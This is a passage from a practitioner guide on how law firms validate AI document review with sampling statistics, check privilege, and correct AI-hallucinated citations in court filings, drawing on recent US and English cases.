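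Suppose a tool sets aside 100,000 documents as irrelevant. A lawyer reads 1,500 of them, chosen at random, and finds 15 that are relevant. Elusion is 15 ÷ 1,500, or 1%, which suggests that the tool missed about 1,000 relevant documents.

Another random sample would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share found and n is the sample size. Here it gives 0.5 percentage points either way. The Wilson interval is more accurate when the count is as small as 15, and it gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.6%. If the firm drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The interval here corresponds to roughly 600 to 1,600 missed documents.

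The share of relevant documents that the tool found also depends on how many it selected, so an elusion of 1% does not mean that it found 99% of them. The table assumes that lawyers have read everything the tool selected and counted the relevant documents.

| Relevant documents the tool selected | Estimated number missed | Recall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 38% to 63% |

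When relevant documents are rare, even a large sample leaves a wide range of possible values for recall. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. If a sample of 1,500 from those set aside contains 10 relevant documents, recall could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. The true range is wider because their calculation treats the total of 10,000 as exact, when it is also estimated from a sample.

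If a sample of n documents contains no relevant ones, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n for the true share of relevant documents, with 95% confidence. If the true share were p, the chance of finding nothing in n documents would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. A lawyer who reads a sample of 300 documents and finds nothing relevant can be 95% confident that elusion is no more than 1%. In a pile of 100,000, that could still be 1,000 relevant documents.

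These calculations assume that the lawyer's decisions are right. A lawyer who can see the tool's answer may agree with it, which would produce a low overturn rate whether or not the tool is accurate. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that she first read the sample without seeing the tool's decisions, then look at the disagreements and log every decision she changes. The log shows how often she deferred to the tool.

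The sample also has to exclude the documents the firm used to improve its instructions to the tool, since the tool will probably do better on those. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest testing the instructions on about 1,000 random documents before running the tool on everything. They also suggest testing again if the firm rewrites the instructions, the supplier updates the model or new kinds of document arrive.

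### Uncertain and privileged documents

Some documents are harder for the tool than others, and one random sample will contain few of them. Suppose the tool was unsure about 3,000 of the 100,000 documents it set aside. The sample of 1,500 should include about 45 of these. If 9 of the 15 missed documents in the sample are among those 45, elusion is 20% in the uncertain group and about 0.4% in the rest. The uncertain group then contains about 600 of the 1,000 missed documents. The firm could read all 3,000 in about 50 hours and raise recall in the first row of the table from 80% to 92%.

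Lawyers should also read the documents that the tool cannot handle properly, such as photographs, poor scans and some spreadsheets. Some tools write an explanation for each decision, which can help reviewers find the relevant passage. But Ahmadia and colleagues warn that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer and may make reviewers too trusting.

Privileged documents need their own review because a single mistake can do so much harm. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 relevant documents for privilege and identifies 45 of the 50 that are privileged. If it makes no other mistakes, it classifies 99.95% of the documents correctly, but a tenth of the privileged ones are released. One of those five could be the email in which the client told its lawyer what went wrong. A lawyer who reads a random sample of 400 of the 10,000 documents has less than a one-in-five chance of seeing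 any of the five.

A better method is to search for the names and email addresses of every lawyer involved, and for phrases such as "legal advice", and have a lawyer read every result, however the AI classified it. She can then sample the rest. She should also read the documents that the AI marked for withholding, since copying a lawyer into an ordinary business email does not make it privileged.

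Under Rule 502(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that accidentally discloses a privileged document keeps the privilege only if it took reasonable steps to prevent the error and acted promptly to correct it. A judge can also order under Rule 502(d) that the privilege survives no matter how careless the party was.

A firm cannot count on getting a Rule 502(d) order. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) reports that in July 2026 John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, refused one because the plaintiffs objected. He was concerned that a party might demand a document back long after its opponent had begun to rely on it. Without an order, a firm may have to prove that its privilege check was reasonable, so it should keep a record of the searches, the samples and who read them. Even with an order, the opponent may already have read the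 email.

### How an opponent contests the review

An opponent can't see the documents the AI set aside, so it usually has to argue from gaps in what it receives, such as a reply without the original message, a month with no emails, or a letter that someone else produced but the company did not.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, people who paid for LinkedIn's Premium service accused the company of monopolising its market. LinkedIn told them in May 2026 that it would narrow its files with 25 search strings and then use Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, to classify the remaining documents as relevant or not. Lawyers would check samples from each category. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Andrew Peck (2026), who as a judge in 2012 wrote the first opinion approving an earlier form of AI review, says the ruling that followed was the first in which a federal court accepted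 generative AI for final decisions on relevance. But he notes that the plaintiffs never challenged the use of aiR, so Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler did not have to decide whether it was acceptable. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* adds that the order does not bind other courts.

The plaintiffs asked for the tool's elusion estimate, its error rate and the number of people checking it. Beeler refused, applying the rule that a party may investigate how its opponent searched for documents only if it can point to a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs' one example was that LinkedIn's search had left 204,444 documents to review, but a total does not show that anything is missing. LinkedIn had also complied with the parties' agreement by disclosing that it was using technology-assisted review (TAR), software that sorts documents by relevance.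 According to ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), the parties had negotiated that agreement in 2023 without this kind of AI review in mind.

Beeler also refused to stop LinkedIn from filtering with search terms first, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the 25 strings were too narrow. Running aiR on everything would have required processing several terabytes of data. The plaintiffs' worry was still reasonable, because a sample of what the AI set aside would not reveal relevant documents that the search terms had missed. If the search terms find 80% of the relevant documents and the AI identifies 80% of those, the combined process finds only 64%. In a 1985 experiment that Ahmadia and colleagues describe, experienced lawyers thought their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when the true figure was about 20%. A firm that filters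 first should therefore also sample the documents that the search terms excluded.

A day after Beeler's order reached the docket, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the same court gave an opposing party more than Beeler had. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was suing Uber, suspected that Uber's reviewers were defining relevance too narrowly, because they had marked only about 10% of documents as relevant. Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant. Uber argued that the sample would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson replied that the same argument would protect the relevant documents too, so no review would ever produce anything. He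 refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% because only 11 days remained before its production deadline.

Uber used an older kind of software that learns from human decisions, so the 300 documents tested its reviewers and not a generative model. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, think the agreement in *Schulte* may explain the different outcomes, and expect courts to differ where the parties have no agreement. Beeler's test can be hard for an opponent to meet, because the best evidence of a deficiency is often among the documents the opponent can't see. Hixson's sample is an inexpensive solution, but it requires a party to show its opponent irrelevant documents that it would normally keep to itself. That is a reason to keep the sample small and to wait until there is a plausible doubt like the FTC's.

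A court may even apply the same approach to people's private accounts. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a 2025 ruling that let Uber, the requesting party, review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute their decisions about relevance.

### What the parties can agree in advance

The safest course for both sides is to settle these questions before the review starts. Bates required this in the July 2026 case, allowing TAR only under a protocol the parties had agreed beforehand. He wrote that without some validation, discovery "would be a black box".

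The most detailed agreement on generative AI so far comes from *James v. Cerebras*, a California case in which a judge approved the parties' terms on 7 July 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists what each side must disclose:

- the model, its version and where it runs;
- how the party chose the documents for AI review, and which types it excluded;
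- every prompt, with any later change marked up and sent within three business days;
- the results of a random sample of the documents that the AI set aside, large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The parties expect elusion of at most 3%. They also agreed to protection under Rule 502(d). Twigger adds in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that a person must confirm each privilege decision.

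On the most cautious assumption, that margin of error requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. The 3% limit is weaker than it looks because it allows 3,000 missed documents in a pile of 100,000. If the tool found only 3,000 relevant documents, it has missed half of the total. Parties who copy this agreement should add a target for recall.

They may also want to leave out the prompts. eDiscovery Today expressed surprise that the *Cerebras* parties disclosed theirs, since a prompt can show what a lawyer thinks matters in the case. Courts have not settled whether an opponent can demand the prompts or the tool's written explanations. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to write the prompts themselves and label them as work product. A firm can usually defend its review without disclosing the prompts if it discloses its method, sample sizes and results with their ranges.

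For the older software, the parties to a Massachusetts antitrust case over health insurance payments filed an agreed protocol in July 2026. Their *Joint Progress Report* (2026) requires at least 70% recall and 60% precision for one type of tool. The review cannot stop until the last three or four batches, at least 1,000 documents in total, contain no more than 10% to 15% relevant documents. The reviewing party must then give its opponent the relevant documents from the last two batches. This disclosure would be useful for generative AI too, because it lets the opponent judge whether the review is still finding important evidence or only trivial emails. The protocol also samples the documents that human reviewers rejected, to check for human error.

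English courts have had less to decide. They have allowed TAR since a 2016 case, *Pyrrho*, and the Civil Justice Council wrote in its interim report that it knew of no dispute over AI in disclosure that had required a judge's decision. It saw no pressing need to make parties state that they had used AI. But it observed that people may test the tool and then take no part in the final sorting, and it expected arguments about whether a party must disclose its prompts and test documents. English firms should keep the same records as American ones in case those arguments arise.

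When an opponent says a document is missing, the firm should enter the complaint in its flag register like any other doubt. The reviewer then finds out where the document was lost. The firm may never have collected it, the search terms may have excluded it, or the AI or a person may have marked it as irrelevant. The reviewer also looks for similar documents lost in the same way. If the prompt caused the error, the firm rewrites it, tests it on a new sample and runs the tool again on the affected documents.

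### Garfield.Law and services that deal with clients directly

Most law firms have a lawyer who can stop an AI output before a client sees it. Garfield.Law offers an AI assistant that helps businesses recover unpaid debts, from the first letter to the small claims trial. *Authorising the Algorithm* (San Miguel, 2025) reports that the SRA announced the firm's authorisation on 6 May 2025. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the firm began with debts of up to £10,000 and that other law firms can offer the service under their own names.

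Before authorising the firm, the SRA asked its owners how they would check the quality of the work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system cannot propose case law, which removes the most familiar source of fabricated authorities, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. The firm also had to supervise claims more closely during the launch to find problems early.

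Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. A June 2026 copy of the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young as head of legal practice and head of finance and administration. He therefore has much the same problem as a sole practitioner, but the system may write far more letters than he could.

The client's approval catches some errors better than others. A café owner who is owed money for catering will notice the wrong amount or the wrong customer, but probably not a claim for interest at a rate the law does not allow. A solicitor has to check for errors like that, and once the service is busy he will need to sample. If 20 of 2,000 letters are wrong and he reads 100 at random, he has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 20. He would do better to sample each kind of letter separately and read every letter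 of a new kind, because software that miscalculates interest once may do it in every similar case.

The SRA's announcement gives no error rate, sample size or minimum amount of human reading, so nobody outside the firm can tell how well the checks work. The firm is still operating. Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) reports that the firm says it won its first judgment in June 2026, when Wandsworth County Court awarded £7,000 to a freelancer who had used the service to prepare her claim. One success is little evidence of the quality of the other claims. The SRA was satisfied enough with the idea to authorise a second such firm, the immigration service LawFairy, in February 2026. According to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), no other country's regulator had taken the same approach.

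### Testing the firm's own review procedure

A firm can use the same methods to find out whether its review procedure catches errors. The flag register alone can't show this, because it contains only the errors that somebody noticed. A month with few flags may mean that the drafts were good or that nobody checked them carefully.

#### Planted errors

A planted error is a mistake that the firm puts into a document to see whether reviewers find it. Liu and Lijo tested AI reviewers this way, and a firm can do the same with people. The general counsel might insert 20 errors into copies of old briefs and send them for review as if they were new. Suppose the reviewers find all ten invented cases but only five of the ten misrepresented ones. Their overall catch rate is 75%, which doesn't show that they missed half of the harder errors. With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for that rate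 runs from about 53% to 89%, so a small change from one test to the next is weak evidence that the reviewers have improved or worsened.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. If the same reviewers found 30 real errors over the same period and their true catch rate is 75%, there were about 40 real errors in total and the reviewers missed about ten. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. The firm can copy errors to plant from its own register and from published court decisions.

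The firm must never plant errors in a live document, since a reviewer might miss one and a false statement the firm wrote on purpose could then reach a court. It is safer to plant them in briefs from closed cases, with the clients' names changed. Staff should know that the firm runs these tests, but not when. The firm should not bill any client for the time. It should use the results to decide what training people need. If it used them to rank or punish people, reviewers might start flagging everything.

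#### Re-reviewing cleared outputs

Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes the firm has thought of. To find other mistakes, someone has to reread work that has already passed review. Each month the firm can pick 25 citations at random from documents it has sent out and give them to a lawyer who did not work on them and does not know whether anyone flagged them. The lawyer runs the same six checks as the first reviewer. The share found to be wrong is the elusion of the firm's procedure.

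If she finds no errors in the first month, the error rate could still be as high as 12% by the rule of three. After a year without an error, she has read 300 citations and the limit falls to 1%. The yearly figure holds only if the firm worked in much the same way throughout. If it bought a new research tool in June, it should start counting again from then.

A firm should separately sample the flags that reviewers closed as "confirmed", because somebody had a reason to doubt those outputs and there are too few of them for a general sample to cover. A small firm can reread them all. A sole practitioner can reread ten of her own old citations each month, starting from the judgments, though she may make the same mistake again.

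An error found in this sample should be handled like any other flag. If the error is in a document that a client or court has received, the firm also has to decide whether to correct it. The firm should therefore begin a re-review only if it is prepared to act on what it finds.

#### Time to close a flag

The average closing time in the flag register can hide long delays. If nine flags take one working hour each and the tenth takes 111, the average is 12 hours and the median is one hour, and the general counsel cannot see from either figure that one flag stayed open for almost three weeks. She should count the flags that missed their time limit and look at the oldest flag still open. If she counts only closed flags, the figures may improve when reviewers leave the difficult ones alone. She should also check that no document left the firm with an open flag and no recorded override.

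Speed is also easy to fake. A reviewer who closes every flag in five minutes and never changes an output may be receiving poor flags, or she may not be opening the cases. The firm can't tell which from her overturn rate, but it can by rereading a few of the outputs she confirmed. It should therefore not set a target for speed unless it also rereads a sample.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

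Two reviewers who read the same document separately can estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some, release them and see how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors in a long brief and the second finds 10. When they compare lists, 8 errors are on both. The second reviewer therefore found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the errors in the brief, and that came to 10, the total is 15. The general formula is:

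total errors ≈ (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) ÷ errors in common

Here the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15 errors. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so one is probably still in the brief. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the reviewers had found only 6 errors in common, the estimate would be 20 errors in all, with 4 still unfound.

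The method assumes that each reviewer works alone and that an error found by one is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Both will notice an invented case but may miss that a later court limited a real one, especially if they trained at the same firm or rely on the same database. The errors they both find are then mostly easy ones, which makes each reviewer look more thorough than she is.

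For example, suppose a brief contains ten easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, which each has a 20% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and they have 8.5 in common. The formula gives 11 × 11 ÷ 8.5, or about 14 errors in all. The reviewers have found 13.5 between them, so they appear to have missed almost nothing. In fact, they have missed 6.5 of the 20 errors. If neither reviewer could find any of the hard errors, the formula would leave them out completely.

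The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the law and the other on the facts, they will find few of the same errors, even if each finds nearly every error in her own area. Both should therefore look for the same kinds of error, and the firm should calculate a separate estimate for each kind where there are enough errors to do so.

To make it less likely that both reviewers miss the same errors, the firm can choose people with different backgrounds and have them use different databases. One reviewer can start from the brief and look up its sources, while the other researches the question first and then reads the brief. The general counsel can also plant a few hard-to-spot errors in a test copy. If both reviewers miss the same ones, she knows that an estimate of one remaining error is too low.

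## Correcting an output that has already left the firm

A firm may find a false authority in a brief it filed weeks ago, but more often an opponent or a judge finds it. The firm then has a few days to learn how far the problem extends, correct it and tell the people it affects. Judges look closely at what lawyers do during that time. In *LNU*, the court imposed severe penalties mainly because the lawyers gave false explanations.

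### The first week

The time limits in the table are proposals that a firm can adapt, but a court order or an insurance policy may set shorter ones.

| Step | When | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the general counsel in charge, stop automatic deletion and stop relying on the document | Within an hour | Rule 11 covers later advocacy as well as filing |
| Read the sources cited in the disputed passage | Same day | Model Rule 3.3, under which the duty to correct depends on what the lawyer knows |
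| Tell the client | Same day, once someone confirms a material error | Model Rule 1.4 and ABA Formal Opinion 481 |
| Notify the insurer | Next working day | The firm's insurance policy |
| Withdraw the false passage by letter to the court | Next working day | Model Rule 3.3 |
| Recheck the whole document and the matter's other filings, then file a full correction | Three working days | Rule 11, Model Rules 3.3 and 5.1(c) |
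| Decide whether to notify the regulator | Within the week | Model Rule 8.3, or the SRA's code in England and Wales |

The lawyer should read the sources before she replies to the complaint. If she replies from memory, she may defend a case that does not exist or give a false reason for the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a US government lawyer who filed a document containing fabricated quotations. When the court ordered the government to respond, he wrote that he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention his use of AI. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly breached his duty of candour. A lawyer who needs more time can write, "We are checking this and will write again tomorrow."

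The recheck should cover the whole document, as it would for a fabrication in a draft. Once the document has been filed with a court, even one false authority also justifies checking the matter's other filings, because the opponent now has a reason to read them all. The reviewer can start with those written by the same drafter or produced with the same tool.

#### What Rule 3.3 requires

The duty to correct under Rule 3.3 covers only material false statements, such as an invented case that supports a main argument. A wrong page number usually isn't material, but the firm should include it in the correction so the judge can find the passage. The duty lasts until the proceeding ends, including any appeal. It applies even if the lawyer has to reveal confidential information, so a client can't instruct the lawyer to leave a false case in the brief.

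The firm should correct the error quickly but also needs time to check for others, so it can write twice. The first letter might read: "Page 9 of our brief of 4 March cites *Dorn v. Pell*. We cannot find this case, and we withdraw the citation and the sentence it supports. We are checking every authority in our filings and will report by Friday." The judge then knows not to rely on *Dorn*, and the firm has not claimed that the rest of the brief is sound.

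The full correction should list each error, state what the source says, and identify any argument the firm is withdrawing. A marked-up copy lets the judge see the changes without comparing two versions. The firm should ask the court's permission if the rules require it, especially when adding new cases, since an opponent may object to a correction that improves the argument.

*Bryan Garner on Words* quotes a court that learned of hallucinated citations only by questioning a lawyer at a hearing. The judges wrote that a lawyer should correct such an error "explicitly and without prompting." A firm that quietly files a new version, or drops the citation from its next brief, has not done this.

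Rule 3.3 covers statements to courts. For letters to an opponent or another company, Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law. A lawyer who repeats or relies on an earlier letter after learning that it is wrong risks breaching that rule, so she should send a correction to everyone who received the letter.

### Telling the client

Under ABA Formal Opinion 481 (April 2018), Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to tell a current client if the lawyer has made a material error. An error is material if a disinterested lawyer would conclude that it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or that it would reasonably cause a client to consider ending the representation even without harm.

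A wrong page number passes neither test. An invented case on the main issue probably passes both, because the judge may distrust the rest of the brief and the client may no longer trust the firm. An invented case on an undisputed point is less likely to affect the result, but the client may still reasonably wonder whether anyone checked the brief, so the firm should disclose that error to the client too.

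The opinion allows a lawyer to consult the firm's general counsel or insurer first, and sometimes to try to fix the error before telling the client. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how long the fix will take. Corrections to court documents are usually public, and the client should not learn of one from an opponent or a journalist, so the lawyer should call the client before the first letter goes out. She should explain what is wrong, how it could affect the case and what the firm is doing about it. The firm should not charge for the correction.

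Opinion 481 finds no duty under the Model Rules to tell a former client about an error that the lawyer discovers after the representation has ended. This affects firms that sample old work, because many of the errors they find will be in closed matters. A firm may still decide to tell the former client, who could be relying on the same false case in another dispute.

In England and Wales, the SRA's code requires solicitors to be open and honest with clients when things go wrong. If a client suffers loss or harm, the solicitor must put it right if possible and explain fully and promptly what happened.

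### When the firm judges its own mistake

After an error, the client's interests and the lawyer's can diverge. The client may do best if the firm withdraws the whole brief, admits that nobody checked it and asks for time to write another. The lawyer may prefer to call the problem a few citation errors, because a full admission could lead to a fine or a negligence claim.

The client may also have to pay for the lawyer's mistake. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the *Ader* case, in which the defendants' lawyers first denied and then conceded using AI without checking it. The court sanctioned both the defendants and their lawyers, and made them compensate the plaintiff for the costs of the delay. A client in that position might want to tell the judge that it did not know about the AI use, but its own lawyer is badly placed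 to advise it on whether to do so.

Under Model Rule 1.7, this is a conflict of interest if there is a significant risk that the lawyer's personal interest will materially limit the work for the client. The firm may continue only if it reasonably believes that it can still represent the client competently and diligently, and the client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. Under Rule 1.8(h), it may not settle a potential negligence claim with a client who has no other lawyer unless it first advises the client in writing to consider getting one and allows time to do so. The SRA's code is stricter, because a solicitor may not act where there is an own-interest conflict or a significant risk of one, even if the client consents.

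For a small error that the firm has already corrected, a frank conversation and a written note should normally be enough. If the error has damaged the case, the client should have advice from an independent lawyer before deciding whether to keep the firm.

The firm and the lawyer responsible may also need separate advice, because the firm's best defence may be that the lawyer ignored its policy, and the lawyer's may be that the firm never enforced it. The general counsel works for the firm and should tell the lawyer so before asking what happened.

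### The insurer and the regulator

Lawyers' liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. Many also let or require the firm to report circumstances that could lead to a claim. If a firm finds a serious error on 20 December and its policy ends on 31 December, it should report the error before the policy ends. The old policy may not cover a claim that arrives in February, and the new one may exclude problems the firm already knew about.

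Insurance policies often forbid a firm from admitting liability without the insurer's consent, but the firm can't leave a false statement before a judge while it waits for the insurer to reply. The letter to the court can avoid this problem by stating facts, such as that a cited case does not exist, without discussing whether the firm owes anyone money.

Model Rule 8.3 requires a lawyer to report another lawyer if she knows of a breach that raises a substantial question about that lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. Lying to a judge about where a citation came from almost certainly meets that test, though one careless citation, promptly corrected, probably does not. The rule does not require a lawyer to reveal confidential client information, so she may need the client's consent before she reports. The ABA's version covers only other lawyers' breaches, but some states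 and individual court orders require lawyers to report their own.

In *Lexos*, Judge Robinson ordered Seth to send her decision to the disciplinary authorities wherever he held a licence, according to National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations*. In *Ader*, the court required that a copy of its decision go to the relevant ethics committees.

Solicitors in England and Wales must promptly report facts, including those about their own conduct, that they reasonably believe could amount to a serious breach. After *Ayinde*, a solicitor who has put a false authority before a court should assume that the judge will tell the SRA, and should report it first.

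### *Leiske v. Kidd*

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware partner corrected his brief within a day, and the correction made his position worse. The plaintiffs wanted the defendants to pay their legal costs as these arose, an arrangement called advancement. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, signed the plaintiffs' brief, which the firm filed in the Court of Chancery on 22 January 2026. In their reply brief on 27 January, the defendants identified fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law in the plaintiffs' brief.

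Rollo wrote to the court the next day. He acknowledged that he had used generative AI to revise the brief and had not verified the citations, and he attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that the corrected brief removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements.

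For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that company directors and other fiduciaries almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is a real decision about using company money for personal benefit, but it does not contain that principle. Removing the quotation marks turned a fabricated quotation into a misrepresentation of a real case, which may be harder to notice.

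The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court the same day to list the remaining errors, and added that they had found similar ones in the plaintiffs' summary judgment briefs. On 29 January, Rollo complained that they should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge. He insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and accused the defendants of seeking a "litigation advantage".

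#### Whether opponents must confer first

Many courts require lawyers to "meet and confer", meaning to try to settle a procedural dispute themselves before asking the judge to decide it. Vice Chancellor Lori Will rejected Rollo's complaint. She wrote that the requirement exists to help parties resolve disputes and that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" about false citations, so the defendants were justified in going directly to the court.

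The false citation has already misled the judge, so the two sides can't agree between themselves to leave it in place. The 21-day wait under federal Rule 11 applies to a motion for sanctions, so an opponent can still point out a false case in its next brief without waiting. A firm that learns of an error from an opponent therefore can't count on having three weeks to fix it before the court hears about it.

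An opponent may still telephone first, which can be sensible if the judge is not about to rely on the document and the error looks like a typing mistake. The opponent should set a short deadline for a correction and tell the court if none arrives.

#### The order of 1 July and the ruling

Will decided the underlying dispute in the plaintiffs' favour on 2 February but left the AI errors for later. On 1 July, she ordered Rollo and his firm to explain in separate affidavits, due two weeks later, why she should not sanction them. Both apologised and asked her not to sanction them (Krebs, 2026, *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*). In August, another firm asked permission to submit facts about what it called inconsistencies in Richards Layton's account (Krebs, 2026, *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions*).

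Will ruled on 13 November. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had been piloting a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. Brinsa identifies the tool as Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product. Rollo used the tool to draft and condense arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

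Will fined him $2,500, which he had to pay personally. She counted against him his early attempt to deflect blame and the false statements he had left in the corrected brief. In his favour, she considered that he had later accepted full responsibility, was sincerely contrite and had a long record before the court. She did not order more training, because he had already completed several courses on AI ethics and taught colleagues about it. She also held that a lawyer who discovers AI errors must go back to the cited authorities, and that it is "not enough to remove quotation marks".

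The court's rule makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Will spared Richards Layton because it had taken reasonable measures before the error. The firm had barred unapproved AI tools in March 2023, formed a working group in 2024 and, in July 2025, adopted a full policy that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's ethics training by January 2026. Will wrote that the firm "did the right thing" and should not be punished for one lawyer's decision to bypass its controls.

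This gives firms a good reason to introduce training and policies early, but the reasoning is open to question. Policies and training are becoming common at large firms, so if they count as exceptional circumstances, joint responsibility may stop being the norm. The lawyer who bypassed the controls also led the firm's work on AI. A firm that lets someone test an unapproved tool should restrict the test to closed matters or require a second lawyer to approve anything that leaves the firm.

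### Will's questions as a test

The questions in the July order are a useful test for any firm. The general counsel picks a brief that contains AI-assisted text and is about five months old, roughly the age of the one Will was asking about. Someone who did not work on the brief gets half a day to answer the questions from the firm's records, without asking the drafter.

| Will's question | Evidence that would answer it |
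|---|---|
| When did the lawyer use the AI tool, who entered the prompts, and how did the output get into the brief? | Saved prompts and outputs, and a draft with the AI passages marked |
| What instructions did the people checking citations receive? | The email or checklist that assigned the work |
| Which tools did they use, and did a lawyer read the cited text? | Copies of the sources with the passages marked, and the name of each reader |
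| Did their corrections reach the final version? | A comparison of the checked draft with the filed brief |
| What did the lawyer do after the complaint, and did he read the opinions then? | Dated entries in the flag register |
| What AI policies were in force at the time? | The dated version of each policy |
| How did the firm communicate them to the people involved? | Training records for each person, including paralegals |
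| What safeguards has the firm introduced or planned since? | A list with a date and an owner for each |

It is easy to overlook which draft was filed and which AI policy applied on the relevant date. A paralegal may find a false quotation and mark the correct text, only for a partner to file an earlier draft because nobody compared the two versions. A firm that overwrites its AI policy each time it changes may be unable to show what its lawyers were supposed to do at the time.

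Each "we don't know" answer shows which record the firm should start keeping. Even good answers don't prove that the brief is accurate. Richards Layton had a policy, a working group and training records, but the false quotations still reached the court.

In its order, the court also asked why Rollo had deleted the quotation marks but kept the propositions. A firm can similarly ask of any correction whether someone reread the source for each changed passage or only edited the words the opponent had complained about.

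### Other corrections, good and bad

Sullivan & Cromwell handled its April 2026 errors more thoroughly. The firm represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, who had filed a motion for urgent help in a New York bankruptcy court. According to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026), the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a nonexistent case.

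Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, learned of the problem on a Thursday and wrote to Judge Martin Glenn that Saturday, 18 April. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* counts roughly 40 corrections in the list attached to his letter. They covered the motion that Boies Schiller had questioned, the petition, two other motions and some declarations. Some corrections fixed wrong page or volume numbers, and others removed quotations that did not appear in the cited cases.

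*Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the firm rechecked every filing in the matter and found no further AI errors, but did find clerical errors, which it also listed. The firm filed a corrected motion with the changes marked. Dietderich took personal responsibility and telephoned Boies Schiller to apologise and thank them for raising the problem. He also told the judge that some errors seemed to come wholly or partly from manual mistakes, although it would have been easier to blame AI for all of them.

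In its letter, the firm did not disclose which lawyers were responsible, and it admitted that its ordinary citation review had also missed the errors. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes Dietderich as saying that the firm was still considering whether to improve its training and review. Although the firm corrected the errors promptly, Above the Law estimated that its clients lost a couple of weeks in their effort to trace money for fraud victims.

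In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon over a family winery, the plaintiffs' side filed an erratum (a notice of corrections) that fixed two false cases but left others in the briefs. The judge later dismissed the claims. An erratum implies that the rest of the document is correct, so one that covers only some of the errors misleads the court again.

In *Flycatcher*, the New York case about a lawyer who relied on repeated AI reviews, 14 of the 60 cases he cited were false, and he kept filing false citations after warnings. Judge Failla entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on its arguments. She also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, which appears to report on the same order, adds that the money went to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, and that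 he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect it.

With so many false cases, even a brief recheck would probably reveal that the problem was widespread. If an opponent names two of the 14 and the lawyer opens ten of the other 58 cases at random, he has about a 92% chance of finding at least one more false case. If he finds one, he has no excuse for an erratum that corrects only the first two. If he finds none, he still has to read the remaining 48, because several could be false.

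#### An error that the lawyer reported himself

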